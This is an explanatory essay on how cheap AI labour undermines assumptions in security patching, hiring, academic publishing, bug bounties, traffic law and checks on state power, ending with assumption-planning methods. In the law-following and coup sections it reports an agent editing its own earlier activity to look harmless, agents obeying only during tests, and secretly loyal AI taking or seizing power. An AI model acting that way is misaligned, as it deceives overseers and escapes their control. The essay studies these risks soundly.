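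By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks is weak evidence that it had, because the precautions may have prevented some and the attack was unusually hard to adapt. Other flaws have left defenders less time to patch. Researchers disclosed wp2shell in July 2026, and attackers were using it less than two days after its fix came out. Monthly patching would have been too slow for that flaw and for the firewalls in Dream's report.

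### Cryptography

Encryption also relies on attackers making slow progress. For most widely used methods, nobody has proved that breaking them is hard. People trust them because skilled mathematicians have tried for years to break them and failed. Key lengths leave a margin for gradual improvement in attacks.

Attacks have usually improved gradually enough for defenders to respond. In 2005, researchers showed that SHA-1, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a file, was weaker than its designers had intended. The first public example of two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint came in 2017. Browser makers and website owners had twelve years to replace SHA-1, and they needed much of that time because so many products used it.

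AI could shorten such warnings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. The companies had found weaknesses and told the US government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

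Keeping the findings private helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery, so, like any disclosure period, it assumes that rivals are slow. A break in encryption would also be harder to repair than the PHP flaws, because companies can replace a weak method in new software but can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The statement is good evidence that the pace of research has become a security concern, but not that any system in everyday use is about to fail.

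### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models. In the PHP case, as far as anyone has shown, the people who wanted the flaws fixed had a working attack first. The developers got ten weeks to prepare a repair they might otherwise have had to write during an attack. A software maker can also search its own code before releasing it, which an outside attacker can't do. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously run their own attacking agents to check that their protections still work, because a change that seems unrelated to security can open a gap.

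In the long run, well-funded projects may well be able to use models to find most of the serious flaws in a program before its release, which would leave attackers less to find. But after finding a flaw, a defender still has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it. In the browser extension experiment, 35 of the model's 54 reports were wrong. A maintainer has to investigate every report, while an attacker can drop any that don't quickly lead to something useful.

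So larger defenders probably benefit sooner. Large companies can search their own code, and major open-source projects get help from outside researchers. The makers of obscure software may never search theirs, and most of the extension developers didn't reply when researchers sent them the results. The accounting firm is among the last to benefit, because its suppliers must first fix their products and it must then install the updates. The evidence for this order is thin and comes mainly from PHP and 200 small extensions.

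The firm can still make its security depend less on attackers' labour being expensive. It can turn on automatic updates and telephone a supplier on a known number before paying into a new bank account. The call works equally well whether a person spent a week on the false invoice or an agent wrote it for a dollar. Automatic updates won't help with equipment whose maker no longer issues them. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Greig that owners of such devices with the PHP flaws should replace them quickly and take them off the network.

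## Institutions that used effort as a filter

Cheap AI labour is useful to honest people as well as thieves, which creates a different problem. Suppose the accounting firm needs a temporary bookkeeper and asks applicants to write about how they would sort out a messy set of accounts. The firm cares what the letters say, but it has also relied on them being tedious to write. People who couldn't do the job would struggle with the letter, and people who weren't very interested wouldn't bother. An AI agent can now write one in a minute.

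Many institutions have relied on tedium as a filter, mostly without writing it down. Tedium sorted good work from bad and kept the number of submissions low enough for someone to read them. An institution can lose one of these benefits without losing the other. A firm with one person to read applications can't handle two thousand letters, even if they are all good.

### Spence's model

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly signal, such as a degree, can show employers who is able even if it teaches nothing useful. The signal has to cost able people less than they gain by sending it, and cost everyone else more than they would gain:

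cost to the strong < gain from looking strong < cost to the weak.

Suppose firms will pay $1,000 for a job done by a strong bookkeeper and $600 for the same job done by a weak one, so looking strong is worth $400. A good letter takes a strong applicant two hours, or $100 of their time, while a weak applicant needs more than a day, or $500. Only strong applicants gain by writing one, so firms can trust a good letter as a sign of a strong bookkeeper.

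Suppose AI cuts both costs by 90%, to $10 and $50. The letter still costs a weak applicant five times as much, but both costs are well below the gain, so everyone sends one and the letters no longer help the firm tell strong applicants from weak ones. If one applicant in five is strong, the average applicant is worth $680, and firms won't pay more than that. The table shows what each applicant has left after paying for the letter.

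| | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 − $100 = $900 | $600 (no letter) |
| With AI | $680 − $10 = $670 | $680 − $50 = $630 |

Strong applicants lose $230 and weak ones gain $30. Applicants can't stop writing letters, because anyone without one would look weak and get only $600. The firm could restore the old costs by asking for letters ten times as long, but it would then have to read them.

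### Cover letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested Spence's idea on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. The study covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored each application on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the job description. The study estimated effort from the time between opening the job's page and applying.

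Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a well-tailored application (one standard deviation above the average) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Once language models were widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the hiring website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time.

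The average number of applications per job also rose, from 28.9 to 62.7. AI's part in this is less certain, because the website's tool wrote only 14% of the later applications and the researchers couldn't see who used other tools. Part of the rise came from people who had never won a job there, whose share of applications grew from 12.5% to 20.7%. The evidence that AI spoiled the signal is stronger, because Galdin and Silbert could compare effort and tailoring in applications they knew AI had written.

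Employers don't seem to have received much worse work. They filled jobs 97% as often as before, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. To estimate who lost out, the researchers simulated the earlier market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing overall because they also paid less, much as in the bookkeeper example. The simulation assumes the signal failed completely, and the researchers did not observe such a change in who got hired.

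### Research papers

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, often before other experts have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce papers. Moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond it.

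Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. At the earlier rate of growth, the September 2026 total would have been about 24,700. The submissions also generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit can't have had a large effect in its first month, although the total might have been higher without it.

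Boboris wrote that AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and the timing fits, but these figures don't show how many of the papers AI wrote or helped write. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, noted that arXiv's category for papers about AI grew more than sixfold over the same two years. Some of the increase may come from interest in AI as a subject. The evidence that quality has fallen is mostly moderators' impression of seeing more thin papers. CERN Courier reports that arXiv suspends authors for blatant signs of unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist. An author who removes those signs can still submit a thin paper.

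A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author could explain it and answer questions about it. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they worry about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

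For the 2027 conference, STOC's organisers limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public with the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, but the final number may be lower because a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

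Submissions to other conferences grew too. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. So many increases at once suggest that AI is a cause, but ICLR had already grown from 12,000 to 20,000 the year before. The organisers of STOC expect many more mediocre papers, but they wrote this before reviewing any submissions.

### Bug reports

The open-source program curl shows most clearly that the volume of security reports can change independently of their quality. Programmers use curl to transfer data, and its founder estimates in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices from phones to kitchen equipment. In 2019, the project began paying for reports of security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Finding a flaw and writing a convincing report took skill and time, so the project could read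 every report. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000.

More than 15% of the reports curl received used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report about a function that didn't exist, which included an invented crash. By September 2025, curl was receiving three or four reports a week, compared with an average of fewer than two since the bounty began (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

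curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. That spring, the false reports practically disappeared, but the total kept growing. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the number of reports at about double the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities and many others identifying ordinary bugs. For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

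Stenberg says that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that accurate ones can take longer than false ones. Most are about minor problems. On 5 November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had rated low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought people with similar tools would probably have reported the same flaws otherwise.

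The evidence that AI caused the flood is stronger here than for research papers. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that every one involved AI, which he could usually tell from the language and length. Duplicates also point to AI, because people who run the same tools find the same flaws. In an informal poll in April, people from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend.

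It is harder to explain why curl suffered so badly in 2025. HackerOne, which hosted its bug bounty, compared it with other open-source projects, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the cause, but those projects also paid rewards, and people reporting to them had access to the same AI models.

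### Proving that a person is there

Some filters check only whether a human is present. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights, which should be easy for people and hard for programs. By 2010, companies were hiring low-paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs and selling the solutions for about a dollar per thousand. The puzzle added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request, which was enough to discourage some spam. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the image puzzles it received from a widely used Google system.

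If a supplier's website used a CAPTCHA that blocked all programs, it would block the accounting firm's invoice agent along with the spammers, even though the agent is acting for a customer.

Online surveys often use trick questions to catch respondents who aren't paying attention. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks. It cost about five cents per survey, much less than researchers usually pay a human. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 false responses would have changed the leading candidate in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

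A small number of responses could have that effect because the race was very close. The experiment shows that this kind of fraud is cheap and hard to detect, but Westwood did not measure how many AI respondents real surveys contain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that published polls have become less accurate.

Fake comments flooded public consultations before language models could write well. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its Internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with a program that invented names. A sudden rise in comments is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that AI was used. Language models make such campaigns harder to spot because they can word every comment differently, whereas older programs tended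 to reuse a few templates.

### Who each repair keeps out

A limit on submissions controls volume directly but sorts people badly. It can severely restrict someone with five good papers while not affecting someone with one bad paper, the reverse of what Spence's model requires. It may still encourage people to send only their best work.

The way a submission limit is written determines which researchers it hurts most. arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. Twenty co-authors could submit forty papers a month between them, while a researcher who works alone can submit two. Avasthi also objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the amount of science people can post now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have.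 ICLR allows authors up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field, so a beginner with two good papers has to hold one back.

ICLR's rule uses a publication record as a substitute for effort. Such a substitute would work poorly on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics, such as a worker's ratings and history on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. An academic record may be more informative, but people new to a field don't have one.

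curl has a gentler limit. It allows each contributor two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) at a time, whether or not they use AI. A newcomer can send a third as soon as the maintainers have dealt with one of the first two.

Limits work only if an institution can recognise the same person twice. LWN reports that curl asked reporters whether they had used AI, but reporters stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It also tried bans, but a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. ICLR requires every submitter to have a profile, and moderates new profiles that have no institutional email address. Getting a profile is therefore easy for a university employee but slower for a retired engineer or an independent researcher. The requirement also doesn't stop a professor from submitting papers without reading them. In surveys, identity checks could discourage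 honest people from answering sensitive questions.

Fees are simple, but a flat fee costs good and bad applicants the same amount. An old proposal for reducing spam is to charge senders a deposit and refund it if their message turns out to be worthwhile. If the deposit is $50, a bug reporter who is right 80% of the time loses an average of $10 per report, while one who is right 5% of the time loses $47.50. Spence's model depends on this kind of difference. But if curl returned deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, at its April rate reporters would lose their deposits on about five of every six reports, often for reporting a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability.

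Deposits and fees also shut out people who don't have the money, and $50 is a far larger expense for a student in a poor country than for a security company. US federal courts charge about $400 to start a civil case, but let people who can't afford it apply for a waiver. Volunteer projects seldom have the staff to judge waiver applications. Stenberg decided against charging for reports because international payments and refund disputes would add work, and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

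curl instead reduced what people could gain, by ending the bounty. Without a reward, inventing a report is hardly worth even a few minutes. The timing suggests that this helped, but the models were also improving, so the false reports might have declined anyway. The people most likely to lose out are independent researchers who depended on the rewards, since a company that scans code to advertise its tools can do without them.

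Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so more people can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) admits that this doesn't reduce the work on each report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The change passes some of the risk to curl's users without keeping any reporters out.

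STOC's video requirement comes closest to restoring the old signal. An author who understands a proof can explain it for 20 to 30 minutes much more easily than one who doesn't. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides but require one of them to appear in the video and give the talk. A determined author could still rehearse an AI-written script, and viewers can't ask questions during a recorded talk.

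Watching all 1,665 videos once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, and reviewers don't have to watch them. Live questioning would be harder to fake, but it would take at least as long and everyone would have to find a time to meet. STOC allows authors to ask for exceptions to its rules, but reviewers may still reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A nervous student speaking in a second language could therefore lose a place at the conference even if the proof is correct.

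## Laws and offices that rely on a person who can refuse or be punished

STOC puts an author on camera partly because a named person who can't explain a proof will be embarrassed. In much more serious matters, courts and governments also rely on people having something to lose. Suppose the accounting firm's owner tells the payroll clerk to leave some wages out of a tax return. The clerk might refuse because omitting them is wrong, or because a court could punish the clerk as well as the owner. An AI agent given the same instruction can't be fined or imprisoned, so whether it refuses depends largely on how its developer trained it.

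Legal systems depend on two assumptions about people such as clerks. One is that fear of punishment deters them, and that a court can hold them to account if it doesn't. The other is that a large abuse of power needs many such people, and some of them will refuse.

### A traffic offence without a driver

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. According to AutoSpies, a car news site, state traffic law applied only to human drivers, so police could cite an empty car for a parking violation but not for a moving violation. This gap didn't matter when every moving car had a driver, who received the ticket and so had a reason to drive better.

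California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let police send a manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when its driverless car commits a moving violation. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as shifting responsibility from nonexistent drivers to manufacturers. The rules also let emergency officials send an electronic order to keep out of an area, instead of relying on an officer to wave traffic away from a fire. The company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

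The notice starts an investigation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, requires them to forward each notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Manufacturers that miss the deadline risk their permits. The department may also restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if it can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026), which gives 1 July as the new system's start date.

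Waymo could already be fined for parking violations, and its record suggests why the state wanted a stronger penalty. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) relays San Francisco's figures of 8,309 parking tickets and $957,008 in fines between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, about $115 per ticket. Waymo got almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet may have grown, so this doesn't prove the fines had no effect, but a company can treat $115 as part of the cost of picking up a passenger. In November, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a Waymo driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

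On the same day, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars on a freeway. Later that month, the department called the company's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred the company from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Taking away one human driver's licence does little to change how others drive, but a restriction on Waymo's permit applies to the whole fleet at once. That makes sense when every car runs much the same software.

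California has decided who is legally responsible for a driverless car. This was fairly easy because the state can revoke Waymo's permit and each car has a number plate. Someone who runs an AI agent on a home computer needs no permit, and anyone the agent harms may never find out who runs it.

### Giving the agent duties of its own

Companies and governments act through their staff, so legislators control these organizations by controlling the staff. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that employees have to obey only lawful instructions and can be personally liable for carrying out unlawful ones. An employer who wants a crime committed must find someone willing to take that risk.

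An AI agent could remove the difficulty of relying on human accomplices, who can refuse or be punished. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever this serves the principal and seems safe. Such an agent would obey the law when breaking it was too risky, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would not fear for itself, and it would have no reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence. O'Keefe and colleagues were writing mainly about future agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert, and they didn't try to predict whether crime would rise overall.

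O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose designing agents to refuse illegal instructions even when nobody is likely to find out. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Current models can read laws as written, so under this proposal agents would obey the law in general, giving priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules about harming others. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which other laws to include and whether an agent may sometimes take a legal risk.

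O'Keefe and colleagues would make the agent a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily any rights. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by arguing that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. A harder objection is that many crimes depend on the offender's intent. They think courts could infer something equivalent from an agent's plans and behaviour, and that lawmakers should choose whichever test best protects the public, whether or not the agent has a mind.

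A duty on the agent achieves little unless somebody has to build the agent to comply. The article offers four sample rules for people:

- A developer must take reasonable care to make sure an agent follows the law.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that doesn't, with some exceptions.
- Anyone who deploys such an agent is liable even without being at fault.
- Anyone who knowingly uses one is liable.

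O'Keefe and colleagues would require an agent to pass a test of lawfulness before it starts work in the most dangerous government jobs. They are less sure about requiring this at private companies, where it could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. They suggest that developers there might only have to disclose how reliably their agents obey the law.

### Whether the owner's liability is enough

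Other legal scholars would hold the people behind the agent liable. Under respondeat superior, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, and several scholars would extend this rule to people who develop, deploy or use AI agents. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, argue that replacing a person with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care.

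Holding the owner responsible is practical because courts can order an owner to pay, which gives the owner a reason to choose a safe agent. California's traffic rules work similarly, and the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity also focused on the customer using the agent rather than the agent itself. If the accounting firm's agent sends a client's tax records to the wrong person, the client knows whom to sue, and the firm probably has insurance.

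O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that owner liability is enough where the stakes are highest, though they don't reject it. Illegal acts by an agent may be hard to detect, and a victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Some companies would have too little money to pay, and governments are often immune from lawsuits.

They illustrate the last problem with an imaginary prison. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue, and the state will probably cover the payment. But the relevant law doesn't allow the prisoner to sue an AI agent, because it isn't a person. In this example the state is immune and the medical staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them, so the prisoner gets no compensation.

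The example exposes a real gap, but legislators could close it by letting prisoners sue the state, a kind of change that O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. The example therefore supports better liability rules about as much as it supports law-following agents. The stronger argument for designing agents to obey the law is that compensation can't undo some injuries, such as lost eyesight.

Their proposal depends on being able to check that an agent will obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts that something can have legal duties without being a full legal person, but questions whether developers can make an agent's obedience last. An agent might follow the law during a test and break it when oversight is weaker. One of the agents in the AISI incident edited its own earlier activity to look harmless, so a good test score would be limited evidence of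 obedience. More than forty scholars discussed these questions at a workshop in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

### Refusal as a check on power

Liability is least useful against somebody who is about to take control of the courts. The country then depends on people refusing to help. When senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

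In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply.
2. These people can refuse, so the leader has to persuade or frighten enough of them.
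3. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of soldiers and officials.
4. A leader could replace them with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

History supports the first two steps, but the rest is a forecast. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and armies still need people to guard buildings, repair vehicles and do most of the fighting.

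Davidson and colleagues also describe two ways to seize power without a leader first openly replacing staff. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. These systems would pass security tests, then act on that loyalty after an army had adopted them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its help with strategy, weapons and cyberattacks to gain power until a coup was possible.

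The proposed safeguards aim to keep any one person from controlling the AI. Developers should forbid their systems from helping anyone carry out a coup, have auditors check for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems among several parties. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, but a secret loyalty planted by one company is less likely to appear in another's model.

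Law-following agents could help too. In one scenario in *Law-Following AI*, a president orders a military team of AI agents to assassinate a rival candidate. A law-following agent should refuse, because the order is unlawful even if the president is immune from prosecution. An emergency decree of doubtful legality would be a harder case. Human officers would probably disagree about whether it was lawful, and their disagreement could slow a coup, but many copies of one model might all reach the same conclusion.

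The leader would also have to trust the AI. A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep the AI under control, so an AI that doesn't share the leader's aims could take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the AI could then take over the government.

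Replacing an army with AI agents would also be hard to hide from the army. Generals, legislators and voters could refuse to hand over the jobs, so anyone planning a coup this way would first need their cooperation. That seems to be the best reason to doubt a sudden coup of this kind in a democracy. However, each replacement might have an ordinary justification, such as saving money. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect governments to feel pressure to adopt agents if foreign rivals do.

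People are an unreliable check, since many officials and soldiers have taken part in terrible abuses. But people do sometimes refuse, and replacing them with agents that never refuse is dangerous. Agents that dependably refused illegal orders could instead make such abuses harder than they are now.

### Governments that no longer need workers

People can lose their influence without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. People have deliberate control through voting and choosing what to buy, but their labour also gives them influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

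Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, employers would pay people less, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want. Strikes would also be less effective.

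A state that taxes its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws, which could make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to secure basic necessities, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

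The income figures are documented, but the loss of influence is a forecast. Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, since some of their governments depend little on taxing citizens and allow them little say. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one with a large oil income, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it isn't a full test of the argument.

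*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do before it happens, and thinks the resulting conflicts could change or reverse the trend.

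Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies and governments that hold out will lose to competitors that don't, and that pressure in one area will undermine resistance in another. Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Success probably depends on timing, because a strike has much more effect while employers still need the strikers.

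## Published methods for finding hidden assumptions

Assumptions that have always been true, such as a government's need for its people's work, are the hardest to find. Military planners, intelligence analysts, safety engineers and software engineers have published methods for finding them, but few people have measured how well these methods work.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army from about 1989. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by projecting current trends, which worked badly over so long a period. The end of the Cold War then made even short-range forecasts doubtful. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from the existing plan instead of a forecast, and work through five steps:

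1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if that would be an improvement).
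5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Their main example is a 1990 draft of the Army's future doctrine. They found 23 assumptions in it, 15 stated and eight unstated. Of the nine they printed as a sample, only the unstated ones were arguably important. One of these unstated assumptions was that the Army's long-range weapons would work against future enemies.

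One published method for finding unstated assumptions is to look for the choices in a plan. If an army plans to emphasise attack over defence, for example, a planner can ask what would have to be true of the world for that to be the right choice. A planner learns much less from a plan to train excellent soldiers, because no army would plan to train bad ones.

For the second step, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the participants thought would matter. One question was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons or propulsion, which cast doubt on the assumption about long-range weapons. Dewar and colleagues thought that finding a plan's assumptions requires people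 who know the organisation well, but that outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail.

Signposts are difficult to choose because they must be clear and hard to fake. In one of the better examples, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project depended on gas prices staying high, and they might fall if European countries dropped an informal limit of 35% on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners worked out what kind of Soviet reform would lead those countries to drop the limit, and which politicians and economists might carry it out. Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list before he came to power. This success was recounted afterwards, so it doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts were useless.

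The accounting firm could apply the same steps to its assumption that only the payroll clerk uses the clerk's account. A signpost would be the account opening files faster than a person can read them. A shaping action would be forbidding staff to let agents use their logins. A hedge would be setting up a separate account for agents before anyone asked for one.

Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful, and called it a success on that measure. This is weak evidence, because planners can find a method useful without knowing what it missed. They also advised against shortening the list of assumptions too early. The disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe, for example, had once looked unlikely enough to leave out.

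### The key assumptions check

Intelligence agencies took up similar methods after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The official commission on that failure found that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted by RAND).

The key assumptions check is the simplest of these methods. According to a summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA guide for analysts, it has four steps. The analyst reviews the current conclusion, writes down every premise behind it, challenges each one, and keeps only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The check is most useful at the start of a project.

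The primer's example is the hunt for the snipers who killed ten people around Washington, DC, in October 2002. Investigators and the press widely assumed the killer was a white man in a white van. A witness had reported a white van, but white vans were so common that the report should have carried little weight. The killers were two black males, one of them 17, in a blue car. Writing down the assumptions might have kept the police from narrowing the search so early, though it would not have identified the killers.

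Hardly anyone has tested whether such checks improve analysis. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) found that none of the agencies asked was routinely measuring this. The few experiments it cites tested related techniques and had mixed results. In 2000, a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and did little in another. In 2004, a method of comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people who weren't intelligence professionals. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view under attack.

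Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence papers. Those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is weak evidence that the techniques help, because more careful analysts may be more likely to use them. An assumptions check may leave no trace in the finished paper, which makes it hard to study. Many analysts said the techniques took too long, and Artner and colleagues warned that the techniques are unlikely to help once they become a box-ticking exercise.

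### Leveson's warning signs

Nancy Leveson later applied RAND's idea to safety in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). She proposed watching the assumptions that made engineers think the system was safe, whereas companies that want early warning of accidents often count whatever is easy to count, such as minor injuries. In her method, engineers record each assumption during design, decide what would show that it was weakening, and say who must check it and how often.

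Leveson often uses the example of TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Its designers required it to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. Beside this requirement, they noted that they had assumed a commercial aircraft flies at no more than 600 knots and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute, and had doubled both figures. Anyone who reads that note can see that TCAS needs to be reviewed before a faster airliner enters service, whereas the engineers who reused Ariane 4's software had no such note in the code.

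Leveson bases the case for the method on past accidents, many of which followed a change that made an old assumption false. This evidence doesn't measure how many accidents the warning signs would prevent. In security, the sign also has to appear before an attacker exploits the change. The arrival of AI agents at the accounting firm would give plenty of warning if someone were assigned to look for it.

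### Four questions and STRIDE

Software teams usually look for threats rather than assumptions. Adam Shostack, whose review of Chromium's threat model appeared earlier, popularised four questions for finding threats. They ask what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough.

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, helps with the second question. It's an acronym for six kinds of threat:

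- Spoofing: pretending to be someone else
- Tampering: changing data without permission
- Repudiation: denying having done something
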